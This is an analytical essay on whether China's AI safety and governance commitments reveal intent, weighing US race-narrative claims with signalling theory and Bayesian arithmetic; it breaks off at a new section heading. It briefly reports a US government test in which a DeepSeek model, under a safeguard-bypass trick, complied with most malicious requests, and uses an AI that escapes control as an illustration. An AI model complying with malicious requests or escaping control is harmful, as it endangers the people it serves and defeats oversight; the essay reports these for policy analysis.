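# China's AI safety and governance commitments as evidence of its intent

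## China's AI commitments and the race claims they are set against

Since 2023 the Chinese government has signed an international declaration on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, agreed with the United States that people rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, backed a national AI safety body and published a plan for governing AI worldwide. Some China specialists cite these steps as evidence that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously. Others discount them as statements that require no sacrifice, bind no one and give outsiders nothing to check. The disagreement matters for policy because much American thinking about AI assumes that China is racing to build the most powerful systems and would not slow down for safety.

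The earliest of the four commitments is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed it at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could do serious harm. The declaration is not legally binding.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting. The two leaders signed no treaty and set up no inspections.

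In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and policy advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. It is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI. CnAISDA cannot impose rules on anyone. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, describes it as a platform for engaging with foreigners, with no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

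In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan, a Chinese government document, calls on other states to cooperate on AI development and safety. It places no duty on China that another state could enforce.

### Who speaks for China on AI

None of the four is legally binding on China, but they came from different levels of the Chinese system, and a statement from Xi carries more weight than one from a laboratory director.

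The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party ranks above the state and sets the direction for its ministries. In April 2025 Xi presided over a study session on AI of the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him calling AI a strategic technology, urging officials to master high-end chips and foundational software, and warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Both sides of the present dispute can cite that speech for support. The Party's 2024 reform resolution is also ambiguous. Among many other things, it called for what Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, translate as an "AI security oversight system". AI Frontiers translates the same phrase as "AI safety supervision system". The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security,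 and officials use it for both technical failures and political threats.

The State Council, China's cabinet, is headed by the premier and ranks below the Party leadership. It issues the national plans, including the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and the later AI+ Initiative for spreading AI through the economy. The ministries do the detailed work. The Ministry of Science and Technology has supported the drafting of a general AI law, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, and the foreign ministry handles diplomacy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planning body, also matters to AI policy; one of its officials publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had the government's backing.

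State-backed laboratories and institutes have expertise but no authority to commit the country. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) both evaluate AI systems for risk, while the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) brings together much of the city's technical community. Some advisers are close to the leadership. CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They can influence the leadership's thinking and are often the first people foreigners meet, but their conference remarks are not government policy.

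Companies' statements about safety and about their ambitions are better evidence of their own intent than of the state's. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. When CnAISDA reissued a slightly expanded version in 2025, DeepSeek was not among the signatories. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI.

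The nuclear statement ranks highest on this scale because Xi made it himself. The Action Plan has the premier's authority, and the Bletchley Declaration has the government's. CnAISDA comes from advisers and laboratories with some state backing, though it is still hard to tell how much.

### Four claims inside the race narrative

The race narrative, which these commitments are supposed to test, holds that the United States and China are competing to reach the most powerful AI first and that neither can risk holding back. People differ on the finish line. Most name artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body that advises Congress, uses a much higher standard, under which AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Many researchers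 would call AI that capable superintelligence.

Terminology also causes confusion on the Chinese side. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the standard Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The term suggests wide application more than a threshold that someone crosses first, so its use in a Chinese plan does not necessarily refer to the American goal. Since 2026, the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" for what almost everyone else calls AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz (2026) reported on that September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is therefore a dialogue about AI. Beijing's agreement to it is not evidence of whether China's leaders expect or want machines more intelligent than people.

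The race narrative contains four separate claims. The goal claim is that China's leaders aim to reach AGI or superintelligence first. The restraint claim is that Beijing would not limit its own AI development for safety's sake. The good-faith claim is that Beijing would not keep an AI agreement it had signed. The structural claim is that mutual fear drives a race whatever either side intends. People who believe one of these often believe the others, but the claims need different evidence and support different policies.

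#### The goal claim

The USCC made the most official use of the goal claim. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a "DX" rating, which gives a project priority in defence procurement. All twelve commissioners approved the report. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". The idea of a secret Chinese programme predated the report. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* story that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

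Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that China would start racing once the Party "wakes up to AGI", and that it could then compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He did not write that China was already racing, and he admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions. He still advised planning for an all-out Chinese effort, which meant securing American laboratories against espionage and building the largest computing clusters on American soil.

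Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a still weaker claim. *2028*, its May 2026 policy paper, describes the Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and argues for tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper also objects to the word "race", on the ground that the contest has no finish line. Wanting to lead in AI could mean wanting AGI first, but it could also mean wanting the most productive factories.

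Most China specialists who have entered the argument have gone for the goal claim. Ó héigeartaigh and Loke write that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI: its influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, its leaders have not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a state crash programme. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Party sees AI "in a very instrumental way", as a means to its economic, political and social goals some five years out. The article adds that the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence at all and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need. Spending points the same way. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock-market listing, against $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into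 OpenAI. (These sources overlap somewhat, since Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-author of the paper on which the Transformer article draws.)

The critics seem to have the stronger case on Chinese policy up to 2026, but their answer to Aschenbrenner is weaker because his claim is a forecast. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer reads the phrase as non-committal, and it may be, but it could also be the first stage of China waking up to general AI, as Aschenbrenner predicts.

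Some people who talk of a race don't rely on the goal claim. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. That is a race for market share, to which China's safety pledges have little relevance.

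#### The restraint claim

The restraint claim, that China will not slow down, has the most influence in American domestic politics. Proponents argue that every rule that slows an American company therefore helps China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that President Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hampered American firms "without asking whether China would do the same". Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal, from data centres to looser copyright rules.

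Anthropic has put forward the most specific evidence. It reports in a paper that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants their chip supply cut, so it has a stake in which figures it presents, but the gap is wide. The figures describe the conduct of companies, while the restraint claim is about whether the government would ever make those companies stop.

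Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke directly dispute the race narrative. They cite work on an AI law since mid-2023, the 2024 resolution, CnAISDA and the Action Plan as "meaningful steps on governance and safety". These are all plans and bodies, and none is yet a case of Beijing holding back a capability because it was dangerous. AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to CnAISDA, concludes that frontier AI safety remains a lower priority in China than development and growth.

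EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. This contrast is less flattering to Washington than the restraint claim suggests. However, Xi risked little by asking, particularly because China is behind and would lose less from a general slowdown.

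#### The good-faith claim

The claim about China's good faith is that Beijing would cheat on an agreement limiting its AI development even if it signed one. The USCC report gives the usual grounds, accusing China of "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements" and of defying its World Trade Organization obligations. The claim implies that policy should rely on superiority and denial, and treat negotiation as a waste of time or a trap.

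The charge concerns trade and maritime conduct. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether China would have the same incentives to keep an AI agreement, and the report's summary does not argue that it would. The critics have largely not addressed the charge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a "strong appetite for cooperation" in China, but that does not show that China keeps the agreements it signs.

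The US government in late 2026 considers at least some AI arrangements with China worth having. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Nine days later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

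#### The structural claim

The structural claim would still hold even if Beijing had no desire to win and was determined to be careful. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a stark version in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished system to preempt its rival.

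Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty rests far more on the claim that a few months' lead on superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage than on Chinese bad faith. Any signatory could gain that advantage by starting a secret crash programme, he argues, and each would fear that the other had started one. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable, in his view, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and a cheat who built a few more gained little. He wants the democracies to build a lead of about two years, so that they can slow down at the dangerous moment and then offer China a deal. Anthropic similarly warns that neck-and-neck competition would push companies on both sides to skip safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

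The same premises can also make a race look worse. If superintelligence promised one side dominance, the other would have a motive to attack before it arrived. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this motive would lead to preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and a strike on the data centres of a nuclear power is hard to imagine. It nonetheless concludes that governments might risk an attack if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. The paper also cites Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, and others on the danger that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war.

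Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the premise that a short lead decides everything. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic's May 2026 paper, he draws on his research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for example, took decades to change military power, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and notes that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants. Ding concedes that AI which speeds up its own development could break the historical pattern, but says organisations would still need time to adapt. His argument is weakest here, because the people he is arguing with expect exactly that kind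 of AI. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society takes a middle position. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he accepts that the competition is real, but questions whether the first to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage, and whether the only rational response is to move as fast as possible while denying China as much technology as possible.

### Which claims a commitment can test

A Chinese safety commitment is much more relevant to some claims in the race narrative than to others, so it cannot confirm or refute the narrative as a whole.

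| Claim | What a Chinese safety commitment could show | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Whether Beijing accepts limits on its own AI development, and acts on them at home | Direct |
| Good faith | Whether Beijing does what it signed, once there has been time to keep or break the promise | Direct |
| Goal | Little, since a government can want AGI first and still want it to be safe | Weak |
| Structural | Hardly anything, since the claim holds whatever either side intends | Very weak |

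The goal claim gets a weak rating because those who make safety pledges may still be pursuing AGI. The leading American companies, for example, have published safety policies and are openly trying to build it. Budgets and the allocation of computing power are better evidence of China's aims than declarations.

There is a serious objection to the rating for the structural claim. Fear drives the structural race, and a credible pledge can reduce that fear by changing what each side believes about the other. So a pledge that could not refute the structural claim might still weaken the race it describes. Whether it does depends largely on the size of the prize. Suppose a government thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, that it would lose *L* by holding back while the rival races, and that racing adds a danger worth *C*. It will race if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *C* is 10 and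 *L* is 20, it will hold back once it puts the chance of a racing rival below one half. If *L* is 1,000, it has to be more than 99 percent sure that the rival will hold back. A credible pledge lowers *p*. Ding's evidence on slow diffusion suggests that *L* is smaller than the race narrative implies, while the Lowy Institute article describes the winner's monopoly as close to infinite, which would make *L* so large that no realistic promise could help.

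American talk of a race can also affect the debate in China. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Transformer reported the complaint, citing Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was there. It is only one remark, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the race narrative could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

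Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is strongest against a general halt, where a secret breach would give the cheater a huge advantage. It is much weaker against narrow promises, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launch or warning the other side of an accident, because breaking them would not win anyone a race. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is one such promise. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that when Bessent described the plans for the channel in November, he did not say whether it was working yet.

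## When a promise is evidence of intent

A Chinese safety pledge is evidence of intent only to the extent that China would have been less likely to make it if it were unwilling to restrain itself. A government that intends to hold back on dangerous AI has reason to say so, but one with no such intention may say the same to calm its rivals, win diplomatic credit or talk its competitors into slowing down. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in hiring and military crises, and much of what they found applies to promises about AI.

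### What cheap talk can convey

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as messages that are costless, non-binding and impossible to verify, but that may still change what the listener believes. Much diplomacy fits this description. Farrell and Rabin think it is a confusion to use the term to mean worthless talk, as people often do. The listener may act on the message, and the speaker may care a great deal about what the listener does. If a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

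In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, a company has to place a new employee, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. It has two jobs, a demanding one that suits an able person and another that suits a less able one. Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, so she tells the truth and the company can believe her. Farrell and Rabin then change a single payoff, so that a low-ability Sally also prefers the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better. Now she would claim high ability whatever the truth, and the company learns nothing from her claim. The claim itself has no direct effect on her payoff in either version, but she has a reason to lie only in the second.

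Farrell and Rabin call a promise about future conduct self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then has a reason to keep it. They call it self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In the stag hunt, a game about trust, two hunters each score 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter scores 0 and the other scores 8. The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too (9 instead of 8). It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag (and score 8 instead of 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise would therefore have no credibility. Farrell and Rabin find some force in his argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

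A mutual slowdown in AI is at best like the stag hunt, and even then a hunter should go for the stag only if there is more than a seven in eight chance that the partner will join. At worst it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise to slow down is then neither self-signalling (a government would want to be believed even if it planned to race) nor self-committing (it would still gain by racing if it were believed). A warning about an accident is easier to believe because a government would usually gain little by making one up. If it tells its rival that one of its AI systems has escaped control and may be attacking the rival's networks, the rival has reason to take the warning seriously, even though sending it requires no sacrifice.

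Most real cases fall somewhere between full honesty and meaningless talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point, the speaker can credibly disclose a rough range but not the exact value. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's willingness to restrain its AI development is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each state wants its rival to think it 0.1 more willing than it is, but no more than that, because a rival that greatly overestimated it would demand limits it could not accept. Precise claims fail because every state would add 0.1 and the rival would learn to subtract it. Two vague claims can work, with states below 0.3 calling themselves reluctant and states above 0.3 calling themselves willing. The rival reads each claim as the average of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A state at 0.2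 wants its rival to see it at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers to admit its reluctance. Once states want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no claim is informative.

A safety declaration may be vague because the parties could not credibly tell one another anything more precise, so vague wording does not prove that the declaration is empty.

How much a listener should expect to learn from talk depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a 2024 lecture, explains that talk can reveal everything when interests are shared and achieves nothing in a zero-sum game. An analyst who assumes that the AI race is zero-sum is therefore also assuming that Chinese statements are uninformative, whatever their content. Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality. A speaker who is being ignored has no reason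 to say anything informative, and the listener then has no reason to pay attention. They consider this outcome absurd where the two sides share a language and some interests. A sensible listener starts from the plain meaning and asks why the speaker would want it believed.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) gives another reason why a state's messages can be informative even when they are private and require no sacrifice to send. A threat can cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the issue at hand, so a state with little resolve has reason not to make one. This reasoning applies less to safety pledges, because making a friendly promise rarely puts relations at risk.

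### Costly signals and indices

When the temptation to lie is too strong for words to be credible, a sender can use a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile for a sender with the stated intent but not for one without it. The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, with education as his best-known example. Suppose a better job is worth 10 to any applicant, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to a loss of 6 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. Only the able applicant gains by earning the degree, so an employer can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

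The 12 matters more than the 6 in this example. Yoder (2026) similarly argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state's signal is credible only if sending it would harm a dishonest state, and that it need not harm an honest one. Critics who ask only what China has sacrificed are therefore asking slightly the wrong question. Admitting inspectors to a data centre might do almost no harm to a government with little to hide, but it would still be strong evidence, because a government running a secret programme there would lose so much.

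*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. A leader who ties his hands arranges to suffer later if he breaks his word. For instance, he might make a promise in public so that people at home will punish him for breaking it, which political scientists call an audience cost. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not he follows through, so it gives him no reason to keep his word, but it shows that he cared enough to spend it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

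Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model does not apply in every real case. Many real signals also combine his two types of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that mobilising troops costs money up front and also makes a state more likely to win the war, and that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects.

Xi Jinping is less able than an elected leader to make a promise binding at home, because no competitive election could remove him for breaking it. Senior Party figures could in principle punish him, but it is hard to imagine them doing so over an AI pledge to foreigners. Foreign governments are more likely to punish China for a breach, but they can do so only if they notice it and can withhold something China wants.

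In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, and dishonest senders can produce it about as easily as honest ones. An index provides some evidence in itself, because observers believe it is tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions and is hard for the sender to fake. A communiqué on AI safety is a signal, while the electricity used by a country's largest data centres, or the share of computing power its government assigns to a single project, is closer to an index.

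Indices have weaknesses too. A government that knows which indices its rivals watch can try to manipulate them, for example by spreading a large computing project over many sites. Observers also choose different indices. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments judge their adversaries, writes that assessments of the threat from a rising China depend on which indicators the observer uses. If one observer reads Politburo speeches and another counts chips, they can reach different conclusions about Beijing even when they agree on all the facts.

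### Reassuring a distrustful rival

An AI safety pledge is meant to reassure a rival that the state making it would not exploit the rival's restraint, whereas much of the signalling literature is about threats to fight. In models of this kind of reassurance, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, and an untrustworthy state prefers to cheat even then. The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A trustworthy state then looks for a concession big enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that it could tolerate the other side taking advantage.

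Scholars have long disagreed about whether such concessions usually exist. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, which leads to conflict even when both sides mean well. Others reply that a well-meaning state should always be able to find a suitable signal.

Yoder's 2026 article takes a middle position, arguing that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than making a credible threat, for three reasons that all apply to China and AI. One is that weakness can make a hostile state behave well for a while, which makes a rising state's promises hard to believe. A pledge that China makes while it trails the United States in frontier AI is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do with a lead. A rising state's threats, by contrast, become more believable as it gains strength.

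Honest states may also avoid reassuring acts, because many of these would make them vulnerable. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted limits on AI might still refuse to let Americans inspect its best laboratories, for fear of espionage or of revealing how far behind the laboratories were. The lack of a strong signal of good intent is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than it first appears.

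Finally, the receiver often cannot tell which concern motivated an act. Yoder notes that states with incompatible goals have an incentive to present their cooperation as addressing whatever the receiver cares about most. If Beijing delays an AI product, it may fear that people will lose control of the system, or that the system will produce text about Tiananmen Square. Chinese officials can describe either fear as a matter of *anquan*, but a foreign government can learn much about Beijing's attitude to frontier risks only from the first.

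### Costly signals applied to AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief uses four mechanisms: Fearon's two, and two more that Quek derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek classified signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. This gives four combinations, and Fearon's types cover two of them.

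| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking it | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other facilities for evaluating AI |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for how data centres use AI chips |
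| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek's examples are military. The United States incurs sunk costs when it builds a nuclear base in an allied country and installment costs for as long as it maintains the base. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because a government pays for them upfront but recovers some of the cost through lower losses if it goes to war.

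Quek also tested the four mechanisms in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what people find credible, which may differ from what is true, but they suggest that a low-cost pledge will persuade few sceptics.

CSET is generous in counting unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands. By its own definition, a signal is costly if the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss for failing to make good on it. A vote at the United Nations meets that definition only if someone is prepared to penalize a country for going back on it. The brief lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms among the sunk costs. A government that wanted such rules anyway, to control what its citizens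 read, would give up nothing extra by adopting them, so they would reveal little about its view of frontier risks. CSET also warns that signals can be noisy, that governments can send costly ones by accident, and that the companies leading AI development may have different interests from the states where they are based.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four mechanisms to a much harder problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. Sunk costs are weak evidence here, because a state that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping them calm while it built its lead, and so would accept any cost that a peaceful state would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands would need a penalty larger than the gains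 from world domination, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. They have more hope for reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and loses if it breaks its word, although the sums would have to be enormous.

They discuss two main problems. The power shift problem is that a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger. The type shift problem is that a state's intentions change, because its leaders are replaced or because they want more once they can have it. The surest remedy would be for a state to make itself unable to cheat, but its rivals would need proof that it had no secret AI systems, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

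The results apply to Chinese promises about decisive power. A pledge by Beijing never to exploit superintelligence, for example, would be weak evidence of intent on its own. The results apply with much less force to narrow promises such as reporting AI accidents, where a modest penalty might be enough to deter a breach. Patell and Guest are also less pessimistic about real governments, which don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible or what their rivals would do with one. Under that uncertainty, a state only has to lower its rivals' fear below the point at which they would act, rather than prove its good intentions. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but still give them some value as evidence, particularly if officials keep stressing the same goals over a long period.

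### Effects beyond revealing intent

A promise can matter even if it reveals nothing about the intent of the government that made it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which earlier writers had often confused. A signal informs others about what a state already wants, while a commitment changes what the state will do. An AI pledge can also create an audience that can punish a breach, which is useful to treat as a separate effect.

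Suppose China signs a declaration on testing frontier models. It may sign because its leaders already want the tests, in which case the signature is evidence of existing intent, though perhaps weak evidence. It may sign for show but change course later, because the ministry that has to carry out the declaration hires people who know how to test models and comes to defend their work and budget. Or the declaration may give foreign governments and Chinese scientists a text to quote if the tests don't happen. This is a form of tying hands, and it works only if those quoting the text have some influence over Beijing.

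These effects call for different evidence. Whether a promise revealed intent depends on the circumstances in which China made it, above all on what an insincere government would have done in its place. A promise changed behaviour if China acted differently afterwards from how it would have acted without it. An audience matters if somebody notices a breach and penalises Beijing for it. Later conduct doesn't prove whether the original promise was sincere, because a cynical signatory may comply when backing out is awkward, and a new leader may drop a promise that the old one meant. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement with China should probably care more about Beijing's later conduct than about its original motive, but the race narrative's restraint claim is partly about motive.

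### How far a promise should move an estimate

GreaterWrong's entry *Signaling* quotes a definition of signalling as taking an action that is more likely, or requires less sacrifice, if the information it conveys is true. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to such an action, starting with the odds that Beijing is willing to restrain its own AI development for safety's sake. The observer then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action if Beijing is willing, divided by its probability if Beijing is unwilling.

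The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. The observer starts with a 50 percent probability, or odds of one to one, that the state is willing. A willing state would almost certainly sign a non-binding declaration, but an unwilling one would probably sign it too, since it has little to lose. For the reasons Yoder gives, even a willing state might well refuse a burdensome step, such as submitting to outside checks, but an unwilling state would very rarely take it.

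| What the observer sees | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China signs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| China refuses to sign | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| China takes the costly step | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 80% |
| China does not take the costly step | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 40% |

The signature raises the estimate by only four percentage points, while the costly step raises it by thirty. The rows for inaction show the reverse pattern. An observer learns a lot from a refusal to sign if nearly everyone signs, but much less from the absence of a costly step that few states would take. That absence still lowers the estimate to 40 percent.

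Four signatures are better than one only if they are separate pieces of evidence. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.19, and together they bring the estimate to about 67 percent. It would take roughly eight to match a single costly step. But if all four follow from one decision in Beijing to look cooperative on AI, the last three are equally certain whether China is willing or not, so they add nothing and the estimate stays at 54 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so a long list of Chinese commitments is weaker evidence than the same number of independent commitments would be.

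The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who initially puts the chance that Beijing is willing at 10 percent ends at 12 percent after a signature and at 31 percent after the costly step. This observer can reason correctly and still think that Beijing is probably unwilling.

The 54 percent figure is not an estimate of what Beijing wants. All these probabilities are guesses, and writing them as decimals makes them look more reliable than they are. The two-way split between willing and unwilling is also too simple, because Chinese leaders disagree among themselves, and a government may accept limits on nuclear launch systems that it would never accept on its leading AI companies.

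Stating the numbers is still useful because it shows where analysts disagree. Suppose one analyst puts the chance that an unwilling China would take the burdensome step at 0.1, and another puts it at 0.3 because she thinks Beijing would accept the burden for good publicity. They agree about everything else, yet the first becomes 80 percent confident that China is willing and the second only 57 percent. Their dispute is about how an unwilling government behaves. They could make progress by looking at what governments that clearly dislike arms control have done for the sake of appearances.

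Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of guesses. If a China unwilling to exercise restraint would still sign with a probability of at least 0.8, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.25, even if a willing China would be certain to sign. A signature could then raise a 50 percent estimate that China is willing to no more than about 56 percent. A Chinese signature is therefore strong evidence of restraint only if an unwilling China would often have refused to sign.

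### Five questions for each commitment

The theory and the arithmetic suggest five questions to ask of any Chinese commitment.

1. **What did it cost?** The relevant cost is the one that a China determined to race would have paid. Money that Beijing would have spent anyway, or rules that it wanted for other reasons, should count for little.

2. **Who could punish a breach?** There has to be someone with both the means and the motive, whether inside the Party or abroad. Without such an audience, even a very public promise does little to tie Beijing's hands.

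3. **Would an unwilling state have done the same?** This supplies the lower half of the likelihood ratio, and the behaviour of other governments offers a rough check. If some of the other countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration had little interest in restraining AI, China's name on it distinguishes Beijing less.

4. **Can outsiders see whether China complies?** A breach that nobody can detect brings no punishment, and unobservable compliance cannot build trust. Promises to do something, such as publishing test results, are usually easier to check than promises not to have something, such as a secret training programme.

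5. **What did China decline at the same time?** If Beijing accepted a weak text and rejected a stronger one, counting only the acceptance would overstate its willingness. Governments also reject texts because they dislike the sponsor, the forum or an unrelated clause, so a refusal needs as much scrutiny as a signature.

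## The Bletchley Declaration and China's choices of what to sign

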